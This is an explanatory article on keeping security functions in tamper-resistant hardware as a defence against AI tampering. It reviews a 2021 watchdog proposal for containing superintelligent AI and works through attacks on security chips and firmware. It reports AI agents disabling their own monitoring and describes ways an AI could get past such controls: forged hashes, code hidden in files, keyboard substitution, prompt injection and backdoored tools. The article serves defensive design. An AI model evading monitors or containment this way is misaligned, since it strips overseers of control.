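# Separating Fixed Security Functions from General Computation as a Defence Against AI Tampering

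## What does it mean to keep security functions apart from general computation?

Keeping security functions apart from general computation means putting the parts of a computer that enforce its rules in hardware that the main processor cannot change. These rules may decide which programs can start, who can read a file, or when a secret key can sign a message. On most computers they are enforced by ordinary software, which shares its memory and processor with the web browser, the spreadsheet and perhaps an AI system. Anything that takes over the processor can therefore change the enforcement too. Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1970s. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the idea to AI safety, proposing "watchdog" devices that keep security features physically apart from the main processor and the operating system.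 The problem is now a practical one. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A machine that can rewrite its own instructions

A processor is a circuit that fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next. Each instruction does something small, such as copying a number from one place to another, adding two numbers, or jumping to a different instruction if two numbers match. The instructions and the data they work on are both stored in memory, a single long array of numbered cells. A data bus, a shared set of wires, carries numbers between the processor, the memory and the other devices in the machine. Firmware is software stored in a device that starts the device and runs its low-level functions. On a laptop,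 it is usually stored on a small flash chip, and the processor runs it before the operating system is loaded into memory.

Because an instruction is a number like any other, a processor can write instructions as easily as it writes text. Installing a program means copying numbers into memory, which is why the same machine can do accounts and play chess. This arrangement is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in 1945. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because nothing about a memory cell marks its contents as a security check. Suppose a login program compares two passwords and jumps to a refusal if they differ. If someone overwrites that jump with an instruction that does nothing, the program will admit anyone while the rest of it works as before.

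The Harvard architecture keeps instructions and data in separate memories with separate pathways. In its pure form, a data write cannot change the program because the data wires do not reach the instruction memory. Many microcontrollers and signal processors follow this design, mostly for speed and predictable timing. It is a weaker security measure than it sounds, because practical versions commonly include special instructions for reprogramming the instruction memory. Laptop processors separate instructions from data only in the small, fast caches closest to the core, and both caches fill from one main memory. Protection depends on whether a write path exists, meaning any route, intended or not, by which one component can change another's code, settings or stored data.

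Hashes and digital signatures are mathematical tools that help to detect changes to a file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes. To make a digital signature, the signer combines the hash with a private key to produce a number. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. A device that stores its maker's public key can therefore check new firmware before running it. But an attacker who can rewrite the checking code, or replace the maker's public key with a different one, can make the device accept altered firmware without breaking the mathematics behind the signature.

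### Why security software falls with the operating system

The operating system divides memory and processor time among programs. Modern processors help it with a memory management unit, a circuit that checks each memory access against a table and blocks a program from reaching memory outside its allotment. Only the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, can edit that table. The table therefore protects a monitoring program from other programs, such as a browser, but not from the kernel. The kernel's only protection is the correctness of its own code. Anything that takes control of the kernel can open up the monitor's memory and alter its code or logs. It can also leave the monitor intact but never let it run.

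The US Air Force faced this problem when it wanted to put users with different security clearances on one computer. James Anderson, a consultant, reported an expert panel's findings in two volumes. Early computers served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each job. Time-sharing put several users' programs in main memory at once, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, observed that this weakened the separation that earlier security practice relied on. Going back to separate machines was an expensive solution. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, estimated that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

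The panel worried most about legitimate users who write programs, because they could modify the operating system and suspend its security controls. Perimeter defences do not stop these users, who already have access. An AI agent with permission to write and run code on a machine is in much the same position.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

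- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

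The demand for smallness came partly from experience with "tiger teams", groups hired to break into systems. Every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded. A failed attempt would have proved little, because the team might have missed a flaw.

Anderson then checked a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against the list. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a rudimentary reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read a file or print, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Successful break-ins had already shown that the system could be tampered with.

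The computer scientist John Rushby later explained the idea with an analogy to an office building in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984). Clerks with different clearances fetch folders from vaults, and a guard in the hallway lets each clerk into only the permitted ones. Even an excellent guard is useless if the offices have connecting doors. Rushby used this to show that a security mechanism can be small and correct by its own design, but the system around it determines whether it is tamper-proof and always invoked. He added that the building might not need a guard if the corridors connected each office only to the vaults its clerks may enter. The builders would then apply the rule once, when they lay out the corridors, instead of a guard applying it on every trip. This is much of the appeal of building security into fixed wiring, but it is also the main limitation, because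 wiring can enforce only rules that someone knew in advance.

The guard and the building together correspond to the trusted computing base: all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not deservedly. A root of trust is the component that is assumed to be correct and is used to check the integrity of the others. Verbauwhede (2021), in *Hardware Security Knowledge Area*, notes that what counts as the root depends on one's role. An application developer treats a security chip as a root, while the chip's designer sees an assembly of smaller parts, down to the memory that holds the key and the circuit that generates random numbers. Moving security into hardware therefore changes which parts must be assumed correct, and may reduce how much must be assumed. Anderson's panel openly assumed in its model that the hardware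 worked, that the system had correctly identified its users, and that guards and locks protected the site.

### Behaving like separate machines

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) sets a clear standard for how much separation is enough. Components that share a computer should have no way to detect that they are not on physically separate computers joined by a few known wires. Rushby had noticed that secure systems of the time applied one rule to every program and then exempted some of them. A program that managed a printer queue, for instance, needed special permission to delete files after printing them. Verifying the kernel was then not enough, because the exempted programs could also breach security, and nobody had a good account of what to prove about the kernel and those programs together.

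One of Rushby's examples is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles readable data from the computer, a "black" component faces the network, and an encryption unit lies between them. The two sides also have to exchange addresses and other packet headers, which cannot be encrypted, so a second line bypasses the unit. The red software is too large to verify and might send secrets down the bypass, so a small censor on that line passes only traffic that has the form of legitimate headers. The design depends on the encryption unit and the censor being the only channels between red and black. Rushby claimed only that the censor can reduce leakage to an acceptable rate.

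Four boxes and some cable would meet the standard directly. To meet it on a single processor, Rushby proposed a separation kernel, a minimal program that gives each component an imitation of a private machine and enforces no other policy. The requirement has an exact form. Let RED(s) be the part of the whole machine's state s that the red component can observe, and BLACK(s) the part that the black component can observe. Suppose the machine carries out an operation for red and moves from state X to state Y. Two conditions must hold:

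- RED(Y) equals the state that red's own private machine would have reached from RED(X).
- BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X).

The first condition means that sharing does not affect red, and the second means that red's activity does not affect black. Four further conditions extend this to input and output devices; one of them forbids another component's device from changing red's state. These conditions describe total isolation, but real components need some channels between them. Rushby therefore "cut" the permitted channels in his analysis by giving each end its own copy of the shared memory cell. If the components are then fully isolated, the permitted channels were the only ones.

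The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, had a working example whose kernel occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including working data. The designers kept it that small partly by banning direct memory access, a common feature that lets a device such as a disk controller write to memory by itself. Such writes bypass the memory management hardware, so a kernel that allows them has to supervise every transfer. The ban is an early example of engineers giving up a convenience to close a write path that doesn't depend on the processor's instructions.

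### Three grades of separation

Present-day computers separate security functions to different degrees.

**Privilege levels on one processor.** The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode and applications in a restricted one. This costs almost nothing extra, and nearly every computer has it. As Verbauwhede notes, the kernel is usually part of the trusted computing base, so this separation offers little protection once the kernel is compromised. A kernel as small as the one at Malvern is less likely to be compromised, but general-purpose operating systems are far larger.

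**A partition within one chip.** Arm's TrustZone, common in smartphones, divides a chip into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a secure world, which runs a smaller operating system. Every request on the chip's internal bus carries a bit that marks it as secure or non-secure, and the hardware blocks non-secure requests for secure resources. An attacker can therefore compromise the ordinary kernel without gaining control of the secure world. But trusted applications from different vendors share that one secure world, so a flaw in one can endanger all the others. Other designs give the secure area its own processor core on the same chip, with a defined interface to the rest.

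Most new PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM can be a separate chip with its own small processor, cryptographic circuits, memory and random number generator, which exchanges messages with the main processor over a bus. It can also be a block inside a larger chip, firmware or plain software. Verbauwhede ranks the separate chip highest for protection, the built-in block next, and firmware and software lowest.

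Running security functions on a separate processor eliminates some attacks. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018, let a program infer another program's secrets from traces left in a processor's caches and other internal components. MITRE's *MID-061*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, notes that such leaks arise only when workloads share a processor. It also lists added cost and complexity as drawbacks of separation, and warns against separating a security decision from the operation it governs. For example, a separate chip might verify a program's signature and send the result to the main processor, which then runs or rejects the program. An attacker who controls the main processor can ignore the result and run the program anyway. The separate chip can't prevent this, even if it is not itself compromised, because it doesn't control whether the program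 reaches the processor.

### Writing, reading and influencing

In this section, "the protected part" means the hardware that holds the security functions. A function is "inert" if its behaviour is fixed or can change only by a route that the main processor does not control. An inert function is not necessarily out of an attacker's reach, because an attacker could have three different powers over the protected part, and inertness does not rule out all of them.

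Writing to a security component means changing its code, settings or stored data, which is the power separation is chiefly meant to remove. Reading it means learning what it holds, such as a private key. A component that cannot be altered can still leak its key, and an attacker can then use that key to produce valid signatures on another machine. Influencing it means steering what it does through inputs it is built to accept. Even a signing chip with perfect defences against writing and reading will sign a fraudulent payment if it accepts signing requests from the main processor and the main processor submits that payment.

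Influence is the hardest of these to see, as Rushby's office example shows. A filing clerk with a private directory works inside the lowest-security vault, which holds 26 folders of different sizes. A clerk with Secret clearance, who is entitled to read there, asks in turn for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. Each request is legitimate, but the numbers, matched to letters of the alphabet, spell ENIGMA, and a secret has reached someone without the clearance to know it. The channel exists because the filing clerk can keep a record of past requests. A component that retains nothing between requests gives its callers much less opportunity to pass information this way.

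Anderson's panel recorded permissions in a matrix, with a row for each part that acts and a column for each thing it can act on. The same kind of matrix could describe a laptop with a main processor, a separate security chip and a flash chip that stores the firmware. In this example, the maker has left the flash chip writable by the main processor so that updates can install automatically.

| | Main memory | Security chip | Firmware store |
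|---|---|---|---|
| **Main processor** | Write, read | Influence only: sends commands and hashes | Write, read |
| **Security chip** | Influence only: returns answers | Write, read (its own memory) | None |
| **Firmware store** | Influence: supplies the first code that the processor runs | Influence, by way of the main processor | None |

An attacker who controls the main processor can get the security chip to release the key to the encrypted disk, even though no other part can write to the chip or read its keys directly. At start-up, the main processor runs the first code from the firmware store, and that code computes a hash of the next piece of software and sends it to the chip. The chip releases the disk key only if the hashes it has received match the expected ones. It has no connection to the firmware store, so it cannot check where a hash came from. The attacker can therefore rewrite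 the firmware to send the expected hashes whatever software is really there, and the chip will release the key as designed.

The weakness is in the top right cell, two components away from the key. A hardware lock that removes the main processor's write access to the firmware store would close this route without any change to the chip. The lock would not change the entry to the left. Software that takes over the main processor after a clean start could still send the chip any command the legitimate operating system could.

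## What did the 2021 watchdog proposal say?

The watchdogs proposed in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* would sit on the wires that carry files and messages, so they could compute hashes themselves and block programs. The security chip in the laptop example could not tell where a hash came from or stop a program from running. Erland Wittkotter, of the company ASI Safety Lab, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, designed the watchdogs with a hypothetical AI far more capable than people in mind, called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their plan also includes laws for such AIs, a currency to pay them in and shelters to keep them in, but little of that affects how the watchdogs work. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect the technology to be worth its cost for ordinary cybersecurity even if no superintelligence appears.

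### The assumed attacker

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume an attacker stronger than the best human teams with the best tools. Above all, it can alter any existing software in compiled form, the raw numbers that the processor runs. The authors expect the attacker to undo the scrambling that programmers sometimes use to make code hard to study, and to remove the checks they sometimes build in to detect tampering while a program runs. They think even an AI of human-level intelligence could program in any language and work out what a compiled program does. On these assumptions, no check that runs on the main processor is safe.

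The attacker can also steal any key that the main processor handles. A program that encrypts a message must hold the key in memory while it runs, so an attacker who can alter the program can make it copy the key somewhere else. The proposal therefore treats every key that the main processor has used as compromised.

This is why they put all the protection in the machine around the AI rather than in the AI's own code. For the same reason, they set aside proofs that nobody can contain a superintelligence, which they read as covering only safeguards inside the code. They expect safety to come from overlapping measures, none of which has to be perfect, and they regard the amount of overlap as a political and financial decision.

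### A guard on the wires

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy chose the data bus because a drive has only one data connection to the main processor and its memory. Software on the processor can send anything over that connection but cannot create another, so a device placed on it handles every request. For that one drive, this meets Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check. A computer's other entry points, such as the wireless chip and the USB ports, each need their own guard. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest retrofitting existing machines with a special cable or connector, which is plausible for a desktop computer but much less so for a thin laptop with a soldered drive.

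A watchdog is a small computer, with a processor and software that covers only the features its job requires. The 2021 proposal's principle is to keep "more inert" security features apart from the flexible computing that the main processor does. These features are not completely inert, because a watchdog still accepts updates.

Each watchdog has a Harvard architecture. It can request data from the main processor, but the data it receives goes into data memory, where it cannot be run as instructions. This prevents the most direct attack, writing new code into the watchdog. But a watchdog has to interpret files and network messages that an attacker may have written. If its software has a bug, a malformed file could make its existing instructions run in an unintended order, so keeping the software small probably matters as much as the Harvard architecture.

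Updates to the watchdog's software bypass the main processor, which can neither read nor write that software. An outside system supplies the hash that the software should have, and a mismatch reveals tampering. The authors do not explain how a device on a drive's cable would reach the network. The device could send encrypted messages through the main processor, which could delay or drop them but not forge them. The authors also want public chip designs, as with RISC-V, an open standard for processors, so that many experts can look for backdoors. Reviewing a design would not show whether the chips a factory delivers match it.

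### Four watchdogs and a key safe

The proposal has four kinds of watchdog. All of them would send reports to outside "evidence recorders" without alerting software on the main processor.

| Watchdog | Position | What it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executable** | In front of a drive reserved for programs, scripts and configuration files | Each file's hash, against a list from a server | Keeps unknown files off the drive and out of memory; removes or updates suspicious ones |
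| **Content** | In front of the drive with the user's own files | Every request to create, read, change or delete a file | Exposes ransomware, and AI software that stores its data in people's file formats |
| **Network** | In the networking hardware | Whether traffic fits a format that the app's or website's maker has disclosed | Blocks or reports suspicious traffic |
| **Processor** | On the data bus, with access to memory and the processor's cache | Altered programs in memory, and covert use of the network, drive, camera or microphone | Freezes the processor for a millisecond, inspects, and reports |

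The processor watchdog has a precedent in *Program and operation verification* (Carpenter, Westerinen and Yadav, 2013), a patent assigned to Microsoft. The patent describes a security module that takes control of the system bus, reads memory directly and checks a program's hash.

If a laptop's memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the watchdog can read 50 megabytes during a one-millisecond freeze, or about 0.3 percent of a 16-gigabyte memory. Suppose it inspects a random 0.3 percent each time, and a small piece of malicious code stays in one place. The chance of having read that code after *n* freezes is 1 − 0.997ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 230 freezes. At one freeze a second, that takes under four minutes and uses a thousandth of the processor's time. One reason the proposal gives for random inspection is that an AI could not know whether it had already been caught. Recognising malicious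 code is harder than reading it, because most of what is in memory is temporary data, for which no list of correct hashes can exist.

The proposal gives encryption its own hardware. Keys stay in "key safes", and separate units encrypt and decrypt data, so no key ever appears in readable form on the main processor. Each safe protects its keys with a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The factory gives each unit the keys it needs to contact the others, so a software imitation would lack them. An important service would also have many equivalent keys, and each device would hold only a few. If a device used a key it should not have, that would show that someone had broken into the device. Wittkotter presented this key hardware separately at a 2021 workshop on hardware security.

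The watchdogs depend on moving encryption off the main processor, because an attacker with stolen keys could sit between a watchdog and the hash server and answer "approved" to every query. The move also lets the network watchdog inspect traffic that would look like random numbers if the main processor had already encrypted it.

The requirement to hide public keys as well as private ones seems excessive. It makes the scheme incompatible with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and with the certificates that TLS relies on, so the authors propose modified versions of both. A watchdog only needs to be sure that an answer came from the server. For that, it could use a copy of the server's public key in memory that nobody can alter, even if everyone could read the key.

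The same devices could also respond to a shutdown signal. A device that received the signal by radio or over the internet would enter a safe mode, remove AI code and keep it from returning.

Wittkotter later argued for several specialised security units, each with its own operating system, that check their neighbours for changes and misuse. A PC usually has a single Trusted Platform Module, and anyone who gains access to its interface can use it in the owner's name without any other component detecting it. An attacker who controlled one of Wittkotter's units could stop it from reporting its own compromise, but the others could still report it.

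How much this adds depends on how different the units are. If an attacker has an independent one in ten chance of breaking each of three units, the chance of breaking all three is one in a thousand. If the units share the same code, a single flaw can let the attacker break all of them, and the chance stays near one in ten. Wittkotter's later description calls for independent operating systems, whereas the watchdogs in the 2021 paper run "standardized operating software". The later version is better on this point, but it requires writing and checking more software.

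### An altered program file

The executable watchdog has the clearest rule of the four, since a file's hash is either on the list or not. The proposal does not specify a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns any file into a 256-bit number. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

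Suppose a company uses an accounting program that pays invoices once a manager has approved them.

1. The maker releases a new version and submits its hash to the server.
2. The executable watchdog fetches the program, computes the hash and finds it on the server's list. It stores the program on the protected drive and keeps the hash in a local list. The main processor takes no part.
3. An attacker takes over the main processor and tries to change one jump instruction in the stored file, so that the program pays invoices without approval. The watchdog blocks the write.
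4. An accomplice removes the drive, makes the same change on another computer and puts the drive back.
5. An employee opens the program. The watchdog reads the file and computes its hash, which is now a completely different number.
6. The new hash matches nothing in the local list, and the server has no record of it either.
7. The watchdog stops the file from reaching memory, reports the event and installs a clean copy.

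The check has to cover exactly the bytes that reach memory. Operating systems often load a large program piece by piece, so the watchdog would have to read the whole file first or keep a hash for every piece. Step 4 also exposes a weakness in the 2021 paper's design, which stores the executable watchdog's own software on a private section of the same drive. An accomplice with physical access to the drive could alter that software too, unless something outside the drive checks it before it runs.

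### Where a matching hash is not enough

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether the file is safe. If the accounting program has a bug that lets a malformed invoice make it run instructions hidden in the invoice, the program's file on the drive is unchanged and its hash still correctly matches the maker's release. Log4Shell, a flaw of this kind, became public in December 2021, a month after the watchdog paper. It let attackers run code on a server by getting a common Java logging library to record a particular line of text.

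The executable watchdog would help by promptly installing a corrected version. Wittkotter later went further, arguing that vulnerabilities would no longer matter because the system would detect or reject any attempt to exploit them. That holds for an attack that has to install another program, but not for one that works entirely inside an approved program's memory, since it brings in no new file to check. Such an attack might run the program's own instructions in a different order.

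A related attack doesn't require a bug in any application. An attacker who already controls the kernel can hide machine code in a photograph, request the photograph, and then make the processor run the code. The executable watchdog never checks the file, and the content watchdog treats it as an ordinary photograph. Only the processor watchdog might find the code, and only if it inspects the right part of memory at the right time.

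Scripts pose a different problem. A script is a text file of instructions that another program, the interpreter, carries out. If the watchdog checked only the interpreter, an attacker could do almost anything with an approved copy of Python. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy anticipated this and included scripts and configuration files among the files to hash. That works for a script that ships with a product, but a configuration file records one user's choices and may differ on every machine, so a central server can't list its correct hash. A person can also type commands directly into an interpreter, which leaves no file to hash.

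An AI agent that writes and runs short scripts as it works would constantly produce new hashes. The proposal has separate rules for software written by an AI. The AI must deposit each program in a public repository and obtain a certificate, and the program may then run only inside a special virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. This would keep AI-written code apart from everything else, and the 2021 design deserves credit for considering the case. However, the agent would need a certificate for even a ten-line script before running it. It is unclear what the certificate would prove if scripts were approved automatically within a second, and the agent would lose most of its speed if people had to read them.

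Model weights, the billions of numbers that a neural network learns in training, fit the design least well. An ordinary program uses them to calculate the model's output. A watchdog could still hash a file of weights. Even in a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, changing a single weight would change the hash. The watchdog would therefore detect if someone replaced the released model with an altered one.

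But nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation, so a listing on the server would show only that someone had released the model. The hash also changes whenever a model is trained further, including when it keeps learning in use. The text a model receives also steers it, much as a script steers an interpreter. If text on a malicious web page causes an agent to delete a company's records, the weights and programs may all be approved ones, and every hash will match. Often the weights are in a data centre, and the machine receives only commands.

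Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that a superintelligence consists of executable code and stored data, and that its memory defines it. This assumption fits a computer virus better than a present-day language model, whose code is short and unremarkable. The content watchdog could still limit what an agent does to files, but it would have to distinguish harmful changes from ordinary work, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

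### What the hash servers add

Everything and everyone that helps decide which hashes are on the list becomes part of the trusted computing base, including the server, its operators, the software makers and their build machines. The key hardware adds the directory that supplies keys and the factory that installs the first ones. The local list slightly reduces the dependence on the server, because known programs can still start while it is unreachable, though new ones have to wait. The server's operators can also learn which programs a machine runs from the hashes the machine looks up.

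A hash server's list can be accurate and still include malicious software. In 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised version. A hash server would have listed it as genuine. Wittkotter later accepted that a malicious AI could plant backdoors through the tools that programmers use. The proposed remedy was to fix affected software once the backdoors were discovered, and to register developers so that anyone who planted malicious code on purpose would risk exposure. Registration may deter a person with a reputation to lose, but it wouldn't deter an AI that had covertly taken over an honest developer's tools.

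Wittkotter also added a middle category for the many files that nobody has registered. A "greylisted" hash is acceptable if there is strong statistical evidence that the file belongs to a known product. This makes the scheme more practical, but whoever supplies the statistics can influence what runs.

The server is a general-purpose computer, the kind of machine the assumed attacker can take over. One false entry could reach every watchdog that uses the list. The trade-off may well be worthwhile against ordinary criminals, since a few servers are easier to guard than millions of laptops. But it concentrates the risk in a few places when the attacker is as strong as the one Wittkotter and Yampolskiy describe, and they don't separately explain how to defend the servers.

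### Publication and criticism

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy posted *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* in November 2021, and its preprint page still labels it "not peer-reviewed". The paper refers to three companion papers by Wittkotter, on malware, ransomware and spyware, for details of the executable, content and network watchdogs. The processor watchdog has no companion paper. The paper lists all three companions, and a fourth on the kill switch, as unpublished.

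There appears to be no public prototype of any watchdog, and no measurement of how much one would slow a computer or how often it would raise a false alarm. Patent Leaderboard's page *Erland Wittkotter* lists four US patents by the inventor, none with a title about watchdogs. The proposal is therefore a design sketch, and its repeated claim that violations would be "easily detectable" is untested.

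The only published critique seems to be *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It responds to the kill-switch paper, which was by then on the ASI Safety Lab website. Much of the post is about how hard it would be to erase a superintelligence from every device in the world, including forgotten ones in fields. One broader objection is that a civilisation able to coordinate such a project would not have released a dangerous AI. This has some force against a worldwide shutdown but little against a watchdog in one company's computers, which would be useful even if no one else installed one.

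The objections to key safes also apply to the watchdogs. An encryption unit protects a message only between encryption and decryption. The critic imagines an AI that changes the keyboard settings between keystrokes, replacing the user's text with its own before it enters the unit. The unit would then correctly encrypt a forged message. A thief could also steal the whole device, cut the board open and have the key safe decrypt whatever the AI supplies. People can be tricked too, and a camera can record a password as someone types it.

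Theft requires someone to be physically present, and a company can guard against it with locks and staff. The keyboard attack requires only control of the main processor, which the 2021 proposal assumes from the start. Preventing this attack would require connecting the keyboard directly to the protected part, along with a small screen where the user could check the message before approving it. The 2021 design has neither the direct connection nor the screen. Wittkotter's later account covers storage and networks first and leaves parts of input and output for a future extension.

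## How can hardware stop the main processor from writing?

Hardware can stop the main processor from writing to a component by fixing the component's contents or by blocking every path from the processor to them. Most designs need both, because a single mechanism rarely covers every path. Verbauwhede points out that even a simple requirement, such as "secure memory" for a key, raises several smaller questions for the hardware designer, including which buses the key travels on and which other components can access the memory.

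Suppose a small company has an AI agent that prepares its payments. The agent runs on a server with a main processor, main memory and a security chip that signs the payments. The security chip has its own small processor and signs at most $10,000 of payments a day. An attacker who has taken over the main processor wants to raise that limit. Four other parts of the circuit board matter:

- a network card, which can write to memory by itself (direct memory access);
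- a management controller, a small computer that stays on when the server is off, so that a technician can repair the server remotely;
- a flash chip, which stores the start-up code for both the main processor and the security chip;
- a debug connector, which the engineers used to test the board.

The designers wanted a board that was cheap and easy to test, and they left six ways to write to the security chip.

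| Route | How the write gets through |
|---|---|
| **Main processor, by address** | The chip's memory shares one range of addresses with main memory, so an ordinary write instruction can change the limit |
| **Network card** | The card can write to the same addresses without involving the main processor |
| **Main processor, by command** | The chip accepts a "set limit" command |
| **Flash chip** | The main processor can rewrite the code that the security chip will load at its next start |
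| **Debug connector** | Anyone with the right cable can read and write the chip's memory |
| **Management controller** | It has wires to the flash chip and to the security chip's debug pins, for remote repairs |

### Filtering addresses and locking the filter

An address filter can block the first two routes. This circuit sits in the memory controller, the part that passes requests to memory, and checks the address of each write against a table of protected ranges. If the security chip's memory runs from address A up to address B, the filter drops any write from outside the chip to an address x where A ≤ x < B.

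Every request has to pass through the filter. The network card's writes don't pass through the main processor's cores, so a filter inside a core would miss them. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) says that neither software nor a device under software's control should be able to interfere with the firmware that protects the machine. The US standards agency NIST issued the final version in 2018 as SP 800-193.

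Many PCs already filter requests from devices. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* describes a version that works during start-up and also covers devices that someone plugs into an accessible slot later. This protection can defend the kernel from a malicious network card. But Windows helps to run it, so it can't defend the security chip from a malicious kernel, which could change the filter's table and then tell the card to write to the chip.

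The main processor must therefore be unable to edit the table once the machine is running. A lock bit, a single memory cell that software can change from 0 to 1 but not back, can ensure this. If the cell holds L and software writes w, the new value is L OR w. The table accepts changes only while L = 0. The start-up firmware fills in the table, sets the lock, and then starts the operating system. *Intel Trusted Execution Technology*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, describes a similar order, in which the firmware protects certain memory regions against direct memory access and locks the related registers as its last step.

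A restart clears the lock so that the firmware can fill in the table again. The protection therefore depends on the firmware that sets the lock. It also fails if an attacker can restart the memory controller alone while malicious software keeps running elsewhere.

Some locks are faulty from the start. MITRE's list of common weaknesses, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), includes two such faults. *Improper Prevention of Lock Bit Modification* covers lock bits that software can still change after they are set. *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* covers locks that stop working when the chip enters a debug mode. It recommends removing such modes or requiring authentication to use them, and testing the locks before and after the chip is made.

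### A mailbox in place of shared memory

Taking the security chip's memory off the shared bus is safer than filtering access to it. A filter has to handle every address correctly, but if no wires connect the bus to the memory, no address leads there and no instruction can change that. The main processor can reach the chip only through a mailbox, a few memory cells that both processors can use. It writes a request there, and the security chip reads it and writes an answer.

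This closes the direct route and the network card's route, but the security chip still has to read messages that an attacker may have written. Suppose each message begins with its own length. The chip sets aside 64 bytes for a copy of the message and keeps the payment limit in the next four bytes. If its code relies on the stated length to decide how many bytes to copy, a 68-byte message will overwrite the limit with its last four bytes. An attacker can then change the limit through the mailbox, even though the main processor has no wire to the memory that holds it.

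The chip would prevent this attack by always copying exactly 64 bytes. It should also copy each message before checking it. Otherwise the main processor could request a payment of $50, wait until the chip has checked the message, and change the amount before the chip signs.

The "set limit" command needs a different remedy because it works as designed. Regenscheid's guidelines require firmware to treat all information from software on the main processor as untrusted. They also warn that an attacker can use a proper interface to make changes that are well-formed but wrong. Setting the limit to $1,000,000 would be one such change. The guidelines therefore call for an administrator to authorise changes to important settings. One method is to require proof, in a form that malware can't imitate, that a person is physically at the machine and not at a remote console.

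A small keypad wired directly to the security chip lets someone enter a new limit without the number passing through the main processor. The company can then remove the command for changing the limit from the mailbox. A button on the board would be a poor choice if the new limit still came from the main processor, because the attacker could wait for someone to press the button and then substitute a different number. With the keypad, the company can no longer change the limit remotely, and it has to keep strangers out of the server room.

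### Read-only memory and fuses

The security chip loads its code from the flash chip, which the main processor can rewrite, so it should check the code before running it. The checking program has to be somewhere the main processor can't change, so it goes in read-only memory (ROM) inside the security chip. The factory fixes the ROM's contents in the pattern of its transistors and wires. The chip has no circuit for changing them, so an attacker would have to replace the whole chip.

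A mistake in ROM is just as permanent. Regenscheid asks manufacturers to weigh the strong protection against the inability to fix bugs. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, advise keeping the root of trust as small as possible, since nobody can patch an immutable one. In Regenscheid's guidelines, "immutable" means only that nobody can change the code in the field by the intended methods. A manufacturer with service tools and physical access might still be able to change it.

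The ROM program needs the board maker's public key to check a signature. Chip makers sell the same ROM to many customers, so the key can't be part of it. Instead, the board maker records a hash of its key in 256 one-time fuses. Each fuse stores one bit, which the factory can permanently change from 0 to 1 with a pulse of current. The key itself can stay in the flash chip, because the ROM program can check it against the hash.

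An attacker who reached the fuse-programming circuit could turn more zeros into ones, but couldn't turn ones back into zeros. About 128 of the stored hash's 256 bits will already be 1. To install a different key, the attacker would need one whose hash also has a 1 in every one of those positions, and finding it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Ruining the chip would be much easier, because a single extra 1 would leave it with a hash that matches no known key. The maker can prevent this by blowing one last fuse that disables the programming circuit.

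### Guarding the flash chip

With these checks, the security chip won't run altered code. But an attacker could still erase its code from the flash chip and stop all payments.

Many flash chips have a write-protect pin that can help stop the main processor from writing to them. Chromium's *Write protection*, a guide to Google's Chromebook firmware, explains how the pin works. A few "block protect" bits in the chip select which regions are read-only. Software can normally change those bits, so a further bit works with the pin to lock them. When this bit is 1 and the voltage on the pin is low, the chip rejects the instruction that changes the protection settings. The pin has no effect when the bit is 0, so if the factory forgets to set it, software can still turn the protection off.

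The protection also depends on what controls the voltage. Older Chromebooks used a screw that someone had to remove by hand. If the management controller set the voltage instead, anyone who took over that controller could remove the protection remotely. Sharing the wire is also risky, because according to Chromium's *write protection*, a separate developer guide, newer Chromebooks use one signal for several chips, and disabling it removes the protection from all of them. On the payment server, a switch inside the case sets the voltage, and the protected region holds the security chip's code.

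A switch is less suitable for the main processor's firmware because someone would have to open the case for every update. For that part of the flash chip, the board has a filter on the wires. Each message to a typical flash chip starts with a command byte, such as hexadecimal 03 for read, 02 for write or 20 for erasing a small block, followed by an address. The filter lets reads through but cuts off a write or an erasure before the message is complete, unless the address is in a region set aside for updates.

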